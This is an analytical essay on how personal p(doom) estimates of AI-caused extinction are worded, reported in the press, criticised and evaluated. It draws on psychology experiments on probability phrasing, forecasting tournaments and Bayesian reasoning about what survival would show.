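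Listeners also required a higher probability when it was stated in the first person. In a medical example that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people judged the minimum probability that would justify advising a patient to take a new treatment. It was about 60 percent for an impersonal statement and about 69 percent for a first-person one. The first-person minimum was also higher for advice about revising for exams. When people filled in the missing percentage in a football prediction, the average was 57 percent after "I am" and 45 percent after "It is". People seem to give a first-person percentage less weight than the same percentage stated impersonally.

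Subtracting nine points from Hubinger's figure on these grounds would be a mistake, since it would leave almost nothing. The treatment thresholds concern a high probability of a desirable outcome, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a low probability of a terrible one. A government can have reason to act on a risk of extinction even when the probability is below 60 percent.

### What the pronoun signals

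The researchers disagree about why the pronoun matters. Fox and Ülkümen hold that the pronoun signals how subjective a statement is, while the choice between "sure" and "chance" signals the kind of reasoning behind it. Teigen and Løhre replied in 2017 that the pronoun identifies who or what is uncertain, such as a person in "I am uncertain" or the situation in "it is uncertain". On their view, a first-person forecast sounds subjective because it places the uncertainty in a person's mind.

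Each side found a flaw in the other's experiments. Fox and Ülkümen complained that Løhre and Teigen had often changed two things at once, comparing "I am X% certain" with "There is an X% probability", so that either the pronoun or the noun could have caused the result. Teigen and Løhre complained that "I think there is an 80% probability" is not a clean comparison with "There is an 80% probability", because it has two subjects and expresses uncertainty twice, with "think" and with "probability".

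Juanchich and colleagues tried to settle the matter by studying speakers. They asked 131 students at a Norwegian university which version of a sentence sounded more natural. The students chose "I am" 88 percent of the time for facts that anyone could look up, such as whether Lithuania is south of Latvia. They chose it 64 percent of the time for future events, such as a football match, and 37 percent of the time for questions that nobody can answer for certain, such as whether Robin Hood existed. If "I" marked subjectivity, it should have been least common for facts that could be looked up, so the researchers sided with Teigen and Løhre.

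But another of their results fits neither account well. Of the Americans who described the roll of a die, 61 percent chose "I am" when the outcome had an 83 percent chance and 40 percent chose it when the outcome had an even chance. The die was equally random and the odds equally objective in both cases. People may prefer to associate themselves with predictions that are likely to come true. Juanchich and colleagues also concede that their results for listeners fit both accounts.

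The dispute matters less for p(doom) than for psychology, because both accounts predict that "there is a 10 percent chance" will sound less personal than "I think there is a 10 percent chance". Teigen and Løhre's objection is also much weaker here, because Hubinger's sentence has the same double form as "I think there is an 80% probability". The comparison is too untidy to isolate the effect of a pronoun, but it is close to the choice that headline writers faced.

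### Why "I think" may not weaken an expert's number

A listener may care about an expert's opinion because an expert holds it. This complicates the obvious advice to a cautious expert, which is to write "I think" so that nobody mistakes an opinion for a measurement.

Juanchich and colleagues tested how people judge football predictions from speakers with different levels of knowledge. In one experiment, 256 French speakers read predictions by Leo, a member of the public picked at random. They thought his predictions were more informative and more often based on statistics when he used "it is" instead of "I am". In another, 81 psychology students in Birmingham read predictions by Miro. Half learned that he had watched every Champions League match for five years and read football magazines, and the rest that he had seen a few matches five years ago. Miro seemed more knowledgeable using "I am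 almost certain" or "I am very uncertain" when he was described as an expert, but using "It is" when he was described as a novice.

This makes sense if listeners are asking where a prediction came from. A novice's own belief is weak evidence, but if he says "it is almost certain", he may have read it somewhere reliable. An expert who says "I am almost certain" is drawing on years of watching football, which is a good source. Fox and Malle found something similar in an unpublished 1997 study, in which most people preferred to follow first-person advice from a professor and impersonal advice from an undergraduate.

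The evidence from Birmingham is thin, however. The 81 students were split into four groups, so only about 20 read each combination of speaker and wording. The researchers also tested eight judgments, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and the smallest they obtained was 0.011. Their prediction about knowledge was right, but they had also expected a novice to seem less supportive of the team and less encouraging to gamblers when he wrote "It is", and the opposite happened. The students' willingness to bet followed the same pattern as their ratings of knowledge, but the effect fell just short of significance.

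Miro also used words rather than a percentage. In both football experiments, changing the pronoun didn't affect how likely people thought Miro or Leo considered a win, but it did change what they thought of the speaker and his sources. This suggests that Hubinger's "I personally think" marks the number as a judgement without making the chance sound any smaller. Readers who know that he leads alignment science at Anthropic may even take the number more seriously because it is his own.

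"I think" can also be ambiguous. It may identify the holder of the belief or express doubt about the number itself, as in "I think the train leaves at 9:40". Hubinger's "personally" favours the first reading, because he wrote "we" about his colleagues' belief just before giving the figure as his own.

### Hubinger's sentence in the headlines

Most readers encountered that sentence secondhand. The day after the post, Axios printed it with "I personally think" intact, under a headline that had no number. Its editors told readers that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", which is a fair description of a credence but would be an odd way to describe a measurement.

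Other outlets presented the figure as a belief in the article but not in the headline. The Chinese portal Sina republished a report from Jiemian News as *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%* (2026; an Anthropic researcher says the probability of AI exterminating humanity in the next ten years exceeds 10 percent). The report's first sentence includes the words "he personally thinks". The first line of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, as reposted by the user lamplighter (2026) on the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, also says that Hubinger "believes there is a more than 10% chance".

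Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, left a longer gap between the paraphrase of Hubinger's post and the post itself, which appears in full several paragraphs later. The headline and opening sentence omit "I personally think" and change "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent. The opening sentence also adds that the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger did not attach to his number. Maxwell does not point out that the post differs from the paraphrase.

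The Slovenian magazine Monitor dropped the personal wording from its summary. In the headline, *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila*, the researcher "sees" a 10 percent possibility that AI will destroy us, and in the summary he "estimated" that such a possibility exists. These verbs still suggest a judgement, whereas "says" does not, because people say what they know as well as what they believe.

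Reporters usually choose "says" over "thinks" because they can vouch for a person's words but not for his thoughts. This habit is sensible in most stories, but here it had the side effect of attributing to Hubinger an impersonal sentence that he hadn't written.

Some verbs go further and make a credence sound like a fact. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, gives AI a chance of killing everyone much as a bookmaker gives a horse a chance of winning. Fox Business, which published the article, gave the web page a different title, in which a senior official "admits" that the risk is greater than 10 percent. Scribner wrote that researchers "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance. People admit and acknowledge facts, usually ones they would have preferred to keep quiet, so these verbs present a credence as something that Anthropic knew and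 has now disclosed.

Other outlets left out the number. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) put Jacob Coxon's warning in the headline and reduced the response from Hubinger and others to "agreement from current staffers". In its summary, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), written for Scripps News, attributes the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". This blurs Hubinger's distinction between what "we" believe and what he personally thinks.

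A rewording can also spread without anyone choosing it again. 650 KENI, a radio station in Alaska, and KFBK News Radio in Sacramento both carried *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) on their websites. The page came from their shared network, and its keywords include "ai-assisted". In its summary, Hubinger warns "of a >10% chance AI could end humanity within a decade". A reader who saw it on both sites might have thought that two newsrooms had interpreted the post the same way. Conversation may spread a rewording too. When Juanchich and colleagues asked people to choose a reply to someone who had said "it is certain" or "it is not certain", most chose one that also used "it is", whether they were agreeing or disagreeing.

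The network's summary also makes a subtler change, as do CBS and SFist. Hubinger wrote in one sentence that AI "could kill all humans" and in the next that he put "it" above 10 percent. These outlets joined the sentences and reported a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI will be able to do it, which must be at least as high as the chance that it will. If AI had a 10 percent chance of becoming able to kill everyone and would do so in half of those cases, the chance of extinction would be 5 percent. Most readers surely take the headline to mean the same as the post, but it is unfortunate that the outlets attached the number to a word as vague as "could".

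These reports are not a random sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common each change was. None of their headlines uses "thinks" or "believes" to describe Hubinger's view, even where the article does. The effect on readers is unknown. Fox and Ülkümen compared "I think there is" with "There is", and a headline of the form "Researcher says there is" falls between the two because it still names a person. Readers might take the claim as his opinion or as a result he is announcing.

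### The complaint about authority

Two critics of the post argued that readers would take Hubinger's 10 percent as an expert finding however he phrased it. Shendruk, a data journalist, wrote that the figure "sounds scientific — like he knows something we don't" and adds authority to a wild claim. She called it "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody had measured or calculated anything. She contrasted it with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and long records, and the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is based on a century of aviation data. She argued that a p(doom) from a well-known expert rests on the expert's reputation, so the public has to trust the source instead of the method.

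Averaging the opinions of many experts did not satisfy her either, because she thought combining baseless numbers only produced another baseless number. She described a 2022 forecasting exercise in which 169 participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. Answers in nearly every group ran from 0 to about 75 percent, and the highest group median was 4.75 percent.

Gold, a software engineer, complained that a stated probability implies both expertise and evidence. On expertise, he pointed out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon had ten years of professional experience. On evidence, he contrasted them with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He accepted that technical people use probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, and he correctly described p(doom) as a subjective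 credence, but he objected to publishing it. He thought researchers could explain how AI might go wrong and warn people "without making up numbers".

Both critics included "I personally think" when they quoted Hubinger's sentence, but they still expected the public to hear it as an expert estimate. Their expectation fits the result of the experiment with Miro, although two writers' expectations are not evidence about the public.

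Hubinger does not seem to have replied publicly to either critic. His strongest answer would be that his statement would still carry authority without the number. "I lead alignment science at Anthropic and I am very worried" relies just as much on his reputation and gives readers less to disagree with.

Gold's point about experience is also weaker than it looks, since Geoffrey Hinton, who has spent decades in the field, puts p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent. A longer career would not make such an estimate a measurement. Gold is right that expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting extinction, and Shendruk quotes the large survey in which Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often forecast badly. A credence like Hubinger's may sound more solid than it is, but whether it has any content when no record supports it is a separate question.

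One practical way to keep readers from mistaking a personal credence for a measurement is to print several experts' estimates together, as Scribner's explainer does. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, gives 99.99 percent, Elon Musk gives about 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers who see only one estimate get no warning of this disagreement, but those who see them together have reason to distrust them as measurements, just as they would distrust two thermometers in the same room that differed this much.

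A bar chart in the same article gives experts' estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 as 21.5 percent. This too summarises opinions, but the decimal place and the bars make it look like a chart of measurements. Fox and Ülkümen suggested that a precise figure has this effect on its own, so that "There is an 87% probability" might seem especially external and more like a statement about a class of cases, but they did not test this. Hubinger's ">10%" is less likely to be mistaken for a measurement because it is a round lower bound.

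### Whether people follow experts' numbers

If the public treated experts' figures on AI as findings, one might expect those figures to be persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* provides some evidence on this from four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. People first gave their probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their probability again.

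The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's probabilities. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public to justify concern. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed to explain how AI might threaten humanity but only described how AI could contribute to making music. It ranked third worst at raising probabilities and third best in ratings of how compelling it was.

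This is weaker evidence against Shendruk and Gold than it first appears, because people made few changes of any kind. In the main round, 65 percent gave the same probability before and after, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. If the researchers divided the 500 people evenly, each argument had about 45 readers, and only about 16 of them would have changed their answers. With groups this small, a few people could move an argument several places up or down the ranking, and one of the eleven had to come last. The decoy's success also suggests that much of the ranking is noise.

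The format of the question also affected the answers. People who used a slider changed their answers more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose between ranges gave lower probabilities from the start, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem acceptable. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the overall shift was slightly upwards.

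A commenter on the post noticed a more basic problem. The argument from expert opinion mentioned that experts put a "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. But the median answer before anyone read an argument was already 11 percent, and the mean was 24 percent. Someone who starts at 11 percent and gives the experts' 5 percent equal weight with her own view will end up at 8 percent:

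(11 + 5) / 2 = 8

AI Impacts would have counted her as unpersuaded, although she had moved halfway to the experts' number. Someone who distrusted experts and lowered their figure out of irritation would have been counted the same way. The poll therefore shows that quoting experts is an unreliable way to make people more worried, but it can't distinguish deference from distrust. To do that, researchers would have to give different people different expert figures, say 1, 5 and 40 percent, and see whether their answers follow the figures. They would also need to attribute the figures to a named expert with a job title, like Hubinger, because the poll described the opinion of experts as a group.

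Even a clear result would answer only part of Shendruk and Gold's complaint. They worry about what kind of number people think they are hearing, whereas AI Impacts measured whether people changed their own estimates. A reader can reject Hubinger's 10 percent because she distrusts Anthropic, even if she thinks it was calculated, or adopt it because Hubinger knows more about AI than she does, even if she recognises it as his opinion. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask readers how they think Hubinger arrived at the figure.

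## Whether a forecast of one event can be right or wrong

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt estimated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, anyone with the records could have caught the mistake. Cosmos Institute contrasts his number with p(doom), which it calls "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for a theory so far from evidence that nobody could prove it false. This criticism goes further than saying that estimates of p(doom) are poor. If the criticism is correct, the public can learn nothing about AI from Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, however carefully he arrived at it.

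### The case that the number is empty

Cosmos Institute does not number its premises, but the argument needs roughly these:

1. A probability is informative about the world only if something in the world could correct it.
2. A count of similar events could correct it, but human extinction has no similar events to count.
3. A forecaster's record on comparable questions could correct it, but there are no comparable questions.
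4. The outcome could correct it, but neither survival nor extinction would show that a figure such as 30 percent was wrong.
5. No market or other mechanism corrects it either.
6. Therefore, a stated p(doom) is not informative about the world.

Defenders of p(doom) often answer that a personal belief needs no reference class. Cosmos Institute replies with Hájek's argument that degrees of belief have a reference class problem too. It adds that if a belief doesn't have to match anything in the world, it can't be wrong about the world.

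Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing for aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They largely agree that people may put probabilities on unique events, and they don't call the extinction forecasts meaningless. They object that these forecasts are unreliable and lack justification, which could in theory change. A government that restricts what people may do with AI has to justify the restriction with more than a forecaster's word.

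Harford also raises the difficulty about outcomes. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, noticed that experts tend to make predictions too vague to be proved wrong, such as that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". He proposed tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

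The fourth premise is true, but it is true of every probability between 0 and 100 percent. A dry day doesn't refute a 30 percent forecast of rain. If that made the forecast empty, every daily weather forecast would be empty too, and Cosmos Institute plainly doesn't think so. A weather forecast has meaning because we can check the forecaster's record on other days. The argument against p(doom) therefore depends on whether a forecaster's success with other questions gives any reason to trust their p(doom), and on whether anything short of extinction could give reason to correct it.

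### The defence of numbers for unique events

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to single events for years, most fully in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and conclude that it is very unlikely. Nobody objects to that statement, although there are no past human landings on Mars to count. But "very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by 2050, or even the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. Percentages are more precise, and a space agency would plan differently for a 5 percent chance than for a 25 percent chance. Alexander sees a percentage as the same kind of statement as "unlikely", with a hundred grades instead of three or four.

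If "10 percent" is empty because nothing could correct it, then so is "AI probably won't kill us", and so is the view that extinction from AI is likely enough to deserve attention. This is a problem for Cosmos Institute, which says that it does not consider AI risk unworthy of attention.

Another complaint is that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander answers that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. He accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars, which are more lightly held than the chance of rain.

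He goes too far when he says that a person with no knowledge should put the chance of AI destroying the world at 50 percent. The same person would also have to give 50 percent to AI making everybody better off and 50 percent to AI changing very little, and the three add up to 150 percent. But his main point still holds. People who find 50 percent absurd do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and a p(doom) is the probability they reach after weighing what they know.

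Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. Suppose they put the chance that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17 percent. An oil trader who acts on their numbers will do better over the years than one who acts on random numbers, so 17 has a practical advantage over 38 or 99. Alexander says that anyone who still denies that the 17 percent is a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and treat it the same way. He then puts his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20 percent.

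The example supports the 17 percent much better than the 20, because the trader gains by making many decisions, and no one will face the end of humanity many times. Cosmos Institute also thinks that the joke name lets people avoid deciding whether p(doom) is a rough heuristic or a serious input to policy. In its view, if p(doom) is a heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of everyone's lives to decide how to spend money, and if it is an input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. The choice is somewhat less stark than it sounds, because a rough number is good enough for a decision that would be the same at 1 percent and at 20. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

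A more modest defence treats such numbers as a ranking. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which means putting likelier outcomes above less likely ones. Toby Ord put the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 1 million from an asteroid, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Readers can learn about his priorities from the order even if every figure is off. The asteroid figure, the only one of the three that someone could check by counting past events, may be well off. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the moon to estimate that risk at about 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's estimate. Salotti's figure leaves the order unchanged, but a ranking can't be multiplied by anything, so this defence gives up the use of these numbers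 that Cosmos Institute objects to most.

### What lies behind a number

Alexander compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20 percent" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". Each statement points to arguments that somebody else has made but is not itself an argument, so a reader who wants those arguments has to look them up.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared the obligations he would have to his grandson if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years. He pictures the debate in layers, with the arguments that occur to everyone immediately at the bottom, the standard answers to them in the next layer, and the answers to those in the layer above. His own main argument in January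 2025 was that an AI couldn't want to kill people unless it had wants. He now places his old arguments in the bottom layer and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

Two people can both say "10 percent" when one has considered only the first layer of the argument and the other has spent years working several layers further up. Alexander is right that a percentage isn't meant to show this difference, but a bare p(doom) is only as useful as the reasoning a listener can find behind it. Gowers also didn't settle on a probability before he took up the question, joined the panel and read a book he had been avoiding. That fits Cosmos Institute's observation that institutions often act under uncertainty without a headline figure, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics.

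### A forecast as a betting price

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler treated a forecast of rain as a fair price for a bet. On this reading, a forecast of a single event needs no reference class, because one event is enough to settle a bet. The forecast is a price, so it can't be true or false, but someone who keeps setting bad prices will lose money.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that bets could also show how confident a forecaster is in her probability. The forecaster names the odds at which she would bet on the event and the odds at which she would bet against it, and a wide gap between them means that she claims little information. For example, she might bet on an event at a price of 5 percent and against it at 30 percent, but refuse to bet at any price in between. If she gave only a single estimate of 10 percent, readers wouldn't see that gap.

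Cosmos Institute objects that nobody can run such a market for p(doom). Bookmakers and insurers improve because mistakes cost them money, whereas no market punishes a mispriced p(doom) and no settlement date arrives. This is only partly right. A forecast with a deadline has a settlement date, which for Hubinger's falls in September 2036. And although nobody can collect winnings after extinction, the person who expects it can take the money in advance. Suppose a sceptic hands over some cash today, and the borrower promises to repay $100 in ten years if humanity is still there. Leaving ordinary interest aside, a borrower whose probability of extinction is p should accept any sum above

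$100 × (1 − p)

That is $90 for someone at 10 percent, $80 at 20 percent and $1 at 99 percent. On top of ordinary interest, the borrower at 10 percent would pay about 1.1 percent a year, the borrower at 20 percent about 2.3 percent, and the borrower at 99 percent about 58 percent. Anyone who willingly pays 58 percent a year either holds a very unusual belief or badly needs cash. Ordinary differences in credit would hide the gap between 1.1 and 2.3 percent.

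The loan also penalises only overestimates of the danger. A borrower who exaggerates it has to repay more than she should have promised. A sceptic who wrongly said zero faces no penalty, because the catastrophe would leave no one to hold him to account.

### Whether skill carries over

Alexander responds to the lack of comparable questions by arguing that good forecasters, such as Samotsvety, are calibrated across events that have little in common. He reports that even the second digit of a forecast is informative, because events that superforecasters put at 23 percent happen closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20 percent.

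*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. On 15 December 2021, four days after the site began asking whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, its users put the chance at 34 percent. They put it at 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Al Jazeera had published an article on 9 February headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The example shows a forecast of a one-off event moving in the right direction as evidence came in, but it can't show that 34 percent was right in December, and the product manager chose it after the forecast had succeeded.

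Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other never goes below 1 percent, so she calls a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times likelier than it is. Each answers a separate set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million answers to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable.

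The conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and everything else drowns the difference. Someone who suspected the cautious forecaster could look only at the events she puts at 1 percent. If their true chances were one in a million, 500 of them would almost certainly pass without a single one happening. If 1 percent were right and the events were independent, that would be very unlikely:

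0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

Five hundred suitable questions would be hard to find, but far easier than a trillion. Even so, the test would show only that she overestimates the probability of the kinds of rare event she was asked about, and extinction might not be one of those kinds.

### The tournament of 2022

The best evidence on whether skill carries over comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity, some with answers due within a few years and others about the end of the century. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to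 share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 early questions that had answers by then. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had also given lower risks, or higher ones, the public would have had a reason to prefer their estimates.

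So the record doesn't show that either the worried or the unworried forecast better. But it is a weak test, because 38 questions on subjects as varied as hydrogen prices, bioweapons and AI benchmarks measure anyone's skill only roughly, and rough measurement pushes correlations towards zero. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

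The check does undermine some advice that Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2024. They wrote that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer those of superforecasters, because specialists usually forecast worse. On the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own field were almost equally accurate, and on questions about AI the superforecasters did worse than the specialists. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

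| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, since a single mistake about how fast AI would improve could have produced all four surprises. If so, the evidence is closer to one ratio of 2 or 4 than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour that a person would get by multiplying four independent results. The evidence is also about what AI can do, so a forecaster who badly underestimated progress may still be right that capable AI will be safe.

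### Testing the steps on the way

Other things would probably go wrong before extinction, so forecasts of lesser events offer another way to correct an estimate of p(doom). Harford sees this as an advantage of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which covers disasters that kill as few as a thousand people. People can observe these smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

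The Metaculus manager's reply gives an example in which one person puts p(doom) at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1 percent chance, and the worried person thinks 80 percent. If it happened, the sceptic would raise their p(doom) to one in a thousand, and the worried person would raise theirs to 10.2 percent.

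The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. Her chance of doom has to be at least the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance of doom after one:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, ten times the total she started with. To be consistent, her estimate after an attack could be no higher than one in 10,000. The mistake is minor, but it shows that outsiders can find an error in someone's beliefs about doom before anything has happened, if that person states more than one of them.

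An attack would favour the worried person's view of cyberattacks by 80 to 1, while no attack would favour the sceptic's by about 5 to 1 (0.99/0.20). How much of this carries over to extinction depends on whether the same beliefs about AI lay behind the forecasts of the attack and of extinction. Cosmos Institute would say that hardly any of it does, because nobody has a model that connects, say, the failure rate of today's safety techniques to the end of humanity. It recommends that researchers make and test smaller claims for their own sake, and it praises the people who bet early on scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI with more computing power and data) because those bets could have failed. Both sides want the smaller forecasts, but they disagree about whether anyone should state a forecast of extinction.

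### What survival would show

Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by September 2036, and the other gives 20 percent. When the date arrives, she can compare how strongly each of them had predicted what happened:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance the first gave to the outcome / chance the second gave to it)

If humanity is still there, the fraction is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and her trust moves from 50–50 to about 53–47. If the other forecaster had said 99 percent, the fraction would be 0.9/0.01, or 90, and her trust in the 10 percent forecaster would rise from 50 to almost 99 percent. Other comparisons with a 10 percent forecast come out as follows.

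| Rival forecast of extinction | Chance it gave to survival | Effect of survival on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.11 to 1 for the rival |
| 1% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 for the rival |
| 20% | 80% | 1.125 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| 50% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| 95% | 5% | 18 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| 99% | 1% | 90 to 1 for the 10% forecast |

Cosmos Institute claims that no observation could settle whether a p(doom) of 95 percent or one of 50 percent is right. If both forecasts had the same deadline, survival past it would shift the odds between them by 10 to 1 (0.5/0.05) in favor of the 50 percent forecast, which is substantial evidence, though not proof. But Cosmos Institute lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100 percent without a date, and no number of years without a catastrophe counts directly against a forecast that has no deadline.

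For moderate forecasts, the critics are right in practice, because nobody alive today will learn from survival alone whether 10 percent was a better forecast than 20 percent or 1 percent. If the two forecasters repeated their 10 and 20 percent forecasts every decade, it would take 26 decades without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the lower one.

Compared with a forecast of 10 percent, extinction would favour a forecast of 20 percent by 2 to 1 and one of 99 percent by almost 10 to 1. No one would be alive to make the comparison, so any evidence from outcomes that a living person can have favours the lower forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to aim high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. That penalty could not be applied after extinction,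 since no one would be left to score the forecasts.

Survival seems to be evidence about a forecast made in advance, even though survivors could not have observed anything else. Philosophers still argue about this. Suppose a man pulls the trigger of a revolver once, unsure whether one or five of its six chambers are loaded. If he lives, he has good reason to favour one bullet over five, by 5 to 1, although he could not have observed his own death.

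### How people judge forecasts afterwards

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen first tested how people judge forecasts by outcome in the 1980s, and he retells the experiment in a lecture, *The two faces of probability* (Teigen, 2025). Economist A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and economist B said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought that B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a second group that the price had reached $20 and asked who had been more right, and two-thirds chose A.

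By the odds calculation B should have won, since he had thought the event more likely. Teigen argues that A got the credit because words of probability have a direction. "Possible" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while "not certain" draws attention to it not happening. When he asked people to complete the two sentences with "because", they gave reasons for a price rise after "possible" and reasons against one after "not quite certain".

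A "10 percent chance of doom" draws attention to doom, even though the speaker thinks survival is nine times as likely. If a decade passes without catastrophe, people might therefore judge that forecast a false alarm but remember a "90 percent chance of survival" as correct. This is an inference, because the economists in Teigen's study used words rather than percentages, and the event they discussed took place.

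Many people seem to treat 50 percent as a dividing line, so that a forecast is wrong if the event happens after a figure below it or fails to happen after a figure above it. The 2016 US presidential election is the usual example. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten remembers the comedian Trevor Noah challenging Nate Silver to explain how Donald Trump could have won when Silver had given him only one chance in three. Another commenter thought that most people take anything below 50 percent to be virtually impossible. These are blog readers' recollections and impressions, not the results of a study. If they are typical, the public blamed Silver for one of the better forecasts, since he gave Trump's win about 33 times the probability that a forecast of 1 percent would have.

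In experiments, psychologists found that when an event happened, people rated a forecaster who had given it a 20 percent chance as more credible than one who had called it "unlikely". Giving a range of 10 to 30 percent also helped. If this applies to AI, researchers who publish a low p(doom) would lose less credibility after a catastrophe short of extinction than those who only called doom unlikely.

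If someone gives a p(doom) of 10 percent and humanity survives, people who judge forecasts by which side of 50 percent they fall on should count it as correct, while people who judge by direction should count it as a false alarm. No experiment appears to have compared the two habits using a low probability and an event that doesn't happen, which is the situation a forecaster who says 10 percent should expect.

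A third tendency favours people who avoid middling numbers. Dietvorst, in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports that people care more about being right than about minimising their expected error. For a single event, only forecasts of 0 and 100 percent can turn out exactly right. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone like the investor Marc Andreessen, whose p(doom) Cosmos Institute gives as zero, could say he had been right, while a forecast of 10 percent would sound like hedging. Yet survival is only 1.11 times as likely under a forecast of zero as under one of 10 percent, so it is weak evidence for his view.

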